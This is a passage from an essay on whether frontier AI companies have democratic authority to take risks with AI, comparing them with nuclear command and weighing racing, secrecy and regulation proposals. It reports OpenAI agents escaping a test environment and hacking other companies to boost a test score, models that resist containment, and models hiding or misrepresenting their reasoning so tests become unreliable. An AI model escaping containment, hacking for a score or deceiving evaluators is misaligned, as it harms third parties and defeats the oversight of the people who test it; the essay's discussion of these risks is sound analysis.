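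Even a correct estimate would not give a company the right to act on it, just as the safest surgeon still needs the patient's consent. A company could answer that the patient can refuse surgery, whereas the public will be exposed to AI whatever the company does. Someone who only reduces a danger, such as a firefighter, doesn't need permission from everyone who might benefit. But an AI company also builds the dangerous technology and decides how much safety to trade for speed. In the example, people would still face a 15% risk, and they might prefer their governments to stop all the companies. The company's estimate can inform that choice, but it doesn't entitle the company to choose for them.

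### Racing against whom?

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says people are racing when they justify an action that would otherwise be bad for others by saying that the world is better off if they win. He proposes several tests for anyone who claims to be in a race: they should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, find out how close their rivals really are, and seriously try to negotiate.

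Saunders's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first. Germany was not close to building one, and he thinks the scientists might have learned this sooner. Albert Einstein, who had helped warn President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing."

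American AI companies are racing both each other and China. Amodei, as Parekh summarises him, says the leading companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. He opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. That is a good reason to try negotiating with them, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, because a government that wanted to avoid extinction might still use AI to control its own people or threaten others.

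The argument for racing to build AI most resembles the case for nuclear weapons when it appeals to fear of China. If that fear is justified, it gives an elected government a reason to decide that the country should race, but it does not authorise a company to make that decision. It also does little to justify the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both are American.

Nuclear weapons are supposed to deter an enemy from using its own, but building a frontier model doesn't deter anyone from building another, and it may show rivals that the next step is possible. Amodei says that well-built AI is likely to be one of the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. That is a stronger reason to develop defensive tools than to make every new model as capable as possible.

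### What may a company hide?

AI companies have one very good reason for secrecy, which is that a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make it work) could run the model without the company's safeguards. Hiding the weights is like hiding a bomb's design. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that companies describe their security in outline to the public and share the details with a government agency on request. This arrangement would come close to passing Dennis Thompson's test if a legislature adopted it, because citizens would know what the companies were hiding and why.

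Hiding the risks is much harder to defend. When a company discloses that it failed to control a model in a test, a thief gains little, but people outside the company learn that they may be in danger. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

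The Institute for Law & AI reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed an incident to both the public and European regulators. It could do this without giving anyone the model. But the institute also cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped to handle such incidents, so Americans may have to rely on companies to volunteer embarrassing information.

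The public knows much less about the companies' newest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. In internal tests, these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the implications of a release also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

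OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and added that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources cannot show how many employees hold these views, and some may have had their own reasons for speaking. But neither reply disputes the central claim that the companies have struggled to control their strongest models. People knew such models existed because Anthropic had just used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. That made the models what David Pozen calls a shallow secret, while the companies' trouble controlling them was a deeper one.

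Employees have also debated whether companies should keep future models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing the models, but it wouldn't stop the models from escaping. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack didn't depend on Hugging Face being a customer. Internal use would also leave a private company as the only user of a tool that might be more powerful than anything its government had.

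A company may not know how dangerous its own model is. Häggström argues that testing becomes circular once a model is clever enough to deceive its testers, because the results are reliable only if it isn't doing so. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. The generals who kept SIOP-62 secret at least had an estimate of how many people it would kill. Even if an AI company published everything it knew, the public might still lack a reliable estimate of the risk.

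That makes criticism from employees particularly valuable, but OpenAI once discouraged it. Saunders says that when he left, the company threatened departing employees with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about it. These non-disparagement agreements did nothing to protect models from theft. OpenAI kept them secret from current employees and took steps to undo them only after they became public.

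### Are the companies claiming to be guardians?

Robert Dahl's guardians were supposed to have a right to rule because of their superior knowledge and virtue, a claim Amodei does not make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and until a law changes this, the company decides whether that point has arrived.

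OpenAI was in a similar position when it drafted its first rules for dangerous models in 2023. According to Saunders, the draft left open whether the company would release a model it knew posed a "critical" risk, which included threats to all of humanity. When employees objected, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. The company then agreed to reduce the risk before any release, and Saunders gives it some credit for this. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the group that advised him, much as an American president can overrule nuclear advisers.

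Companies can therefore act as guardians without claiming to be guardians. Dahl's main objection applies to them, because an engineer can know how a model works without knowing how much danger other people should accept. They also have less technical knowledge to rely on than the physicists who built the bomb. Saunders ranks kinds of evidence about safety, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. He puts a solid theory that allows a precise estimate of the risk just below proof, and such a theory is possible in nuclear physics but probably not in AI. He could imagine accepting the Trinity test because the calculations were so convincing, but he would probably have opposed it if they had left a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

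### How the two kinds of power differ

The table compares the head of a frontier AI company with an American president, who has a better electoral claim than most people who control nuclear weapons.

| | A US president who can order a nuclear strike | The head of a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Elected? | Yes, by Americans only | No |
| Public or private purpose? | Public: to defend the country and its allies | Mainly private, though some companies also have a stated public mission |
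| Who benefits? | Citizens and allies, if deterrence works; perhaps others, if it prevents a wider war | Investors, employees and customers; potentially everyone, if AI cures diseases or reduces poverty |
| How well do people understand the danger? | They know what a bomb does to a city, but not how likely a war is or how many would starve | Poorly; experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible at all |
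| Can anyone reverse the decision? | Nobody can recall a missile | A company can stop training or withdraw a product, but cannot recall stolen weights or an escaped model |

Two of these differences favour the companies. AI could bring enormous benefits to people in every country, while a nuclear deterrent at best prevents a disaster. A company can also change its mind at many points between starting to train a model and releasing it. But somebody else could say no at each of those points, which weakens the argument that companies have no time to ask.

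A company's private purpose matters even if its leaders are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. A president can also have selfish reasons for starting a war, but voters don't normally invest in the presidency for profit, as shareholders do in a company.

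### The employees ask for a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated development here means AI doing the work of building better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

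The letter addresses the prisoner's dilemma directly, since a government could slow all the companies at once. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the groundwork must be laid before an emergency, because companies and governments that waited for one would either fail to cooperate or have to use much worse methods. The United States made the mistake of waiting with nuclear command, so Schlesinger and Milley each had to improvise checks on a president he feared.

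The employees who signed the letter cannot consent on behalf of the public, but they asked a public authority to act, which is more democratic than a private agreement between their employers would be. Their request does not specify who would decide when to slow down. If the companies decided, there would be a way to slow down, but the public could not use it.

The government left most of the responsibility with the companies. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that companies had a duty to make AI safe, according to Kyle Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary agreement with Donald Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating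 ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

An elected president therefore knew of the danger and publicly chose to rely on the companies, which gives them a better claim to authorisation than if the president had said nothing. But the agreement set no limit on the risk they could take, and Congress did not vote on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

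### Amodei's speed limit

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous models. His November essay goes further, proposing that companies be required to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could stop a company from training or releasing one. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as some supervisors do in banks. An agency could also block any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

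These rules would remove some of the secrecy around unreleased models and give officials control early enough to be useful. Parekh says the power to stop training nearly amounts to a licence to train. Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

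Häggström supposes that AI might become dangerously capable after six more generations of models. Under the voluntary version, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while under the legal version, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei said in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. By his standard, the legal version might give them barely enough time, and the voluntary version gives them far too little.

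A longer wait could also let China catch up if China did not observe it, since two full 90-day delays could use up a six-month lead. Amodei's answer is to tighten controls on the export of advanced chips to China. That might preserve the lead, but it could also make China less willing to agree to a limit of its own.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise those limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the proposal mentions no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement. A company that thought its rivals were cheating would therefore be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

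### Who would benefit from the rules?

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that calls for regulation have led critics to accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to control the rules that should restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that his latest proposals have met with a chilly reception outside the company. David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, raised a different objection in September. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he told companies that they did not need the government's permission to slow down.

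He was right that companies don't need permission to slow down, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. A company that asks for a law also shouldn't use the lack of one as an excuse. But voluntary delays leave the decision with the companies. If Anthropic slows down and its rivals don't, the public still faces whatever risk the least careful company chooses.

Karpf complained in September that Anthropic consistently asked for rules that suited Anthropic, which amounts to a charge of regulatory capture. A law that made every company adopt the tests Anthropic already used would cost competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. But the November rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a small start-up. A company that wanted only to hinder its rivals would also have little reason to let the government halt its own training or to remain open to lawsuits.

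Capture could still happen later, when officials choose the testers and decide what counts as dangerous. Karpf's best example is the evaluators who would work inside the companies. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who sits among its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. He says bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose enormous fines. In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this objection by asking for a legal requirement. It would still matter who paid the evaluators and whether they could take a job with the company afterwards.

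A company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule don't make the rule illegitimate. Legislators can listen to Anthropic, its rivals and its critics, and then write a rule that none of them wanted. This guards against regulatory capture better than rejecting every rule an AI company likes, which would leave the companies in charge anyway.

The details determine whether such a law would give the public any real control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal agency would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency could not block a model, and a company could release it if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency could therefore let models through without finishing their evaluations.

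The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal limit on the risk itself, such as a 1% existential risk per month, which independent assessors would measure. A 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>). Assessors might be able to say whether a company had kept within the limit, though nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk reliably. But choosing the limit is a political decision, and voters should see it as an annual figure before their representatives approve it.

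Congress may soon have to decide whether to restrain AI companies. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and he hopes this will produce a modest law. If Trump vetoed a bill, the companies could still say that an elected president had declined to restrain them, but not that Congress had agreed.

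### If the government took over

If private companies have no mandate, the government could run frontier AI itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project. That would put elected officials in charge and make the profit motive matter much less, but it would not necessarily give citizens any control over a dangerous technology.

William Saunders notes that the government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. The scientists lost their influence too. Leo Szilard, who had joined Einstein in warning Roosevelt about the bomb, organised a petition in 1945 asking Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. Researchers at AI companies can now resign and publish a warning that millions read, but in a secret government programme they might go to prison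 for publishing one.

Government control could also weaken a check that Elaine Scarry thinks nuclear weapons destroyed, a leader's need for many people's cooperation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes a similar point about government in general. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and do not always want what the president wants, so a president would need fewer people to agree if AI systems did their work. AI might remove the need for cooperation in policing, intelligence and much else, as missiles do in nuclear war. The institute suggests requiring Congress to consent to the government's major uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

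After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Many citizens may be grateful that Anthropic restrained an elected government, but its refusal, like Milley's telephone calls, depended on the conscience of unelected people. A law against mass surveillance would be a more reliable and democratic protection.

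Regulation carries less of this danger than ownership. An agency that can only stop a company from training or releasing a model does not give the president a model to use, just as the power to veto a nuclear launch does not include the power to order one. The agency could keep the weights secret and still publish its standards, its decisions and the reasons for them. But it could also abuse its power, for instance by blocking a company that had refused to help the Pentagon. Amodei asks for a defined procedure so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. Congress could add a right of appeal to the courts, which would have weeks or months to hear a case, time they would not have before a nuclear launch.

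An American agency would still answer only to Americans. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could help China protect itself after an accident at an American company, but it would give China no say in whether the company took the risk, and it would not alert other countries, such as Brazil.
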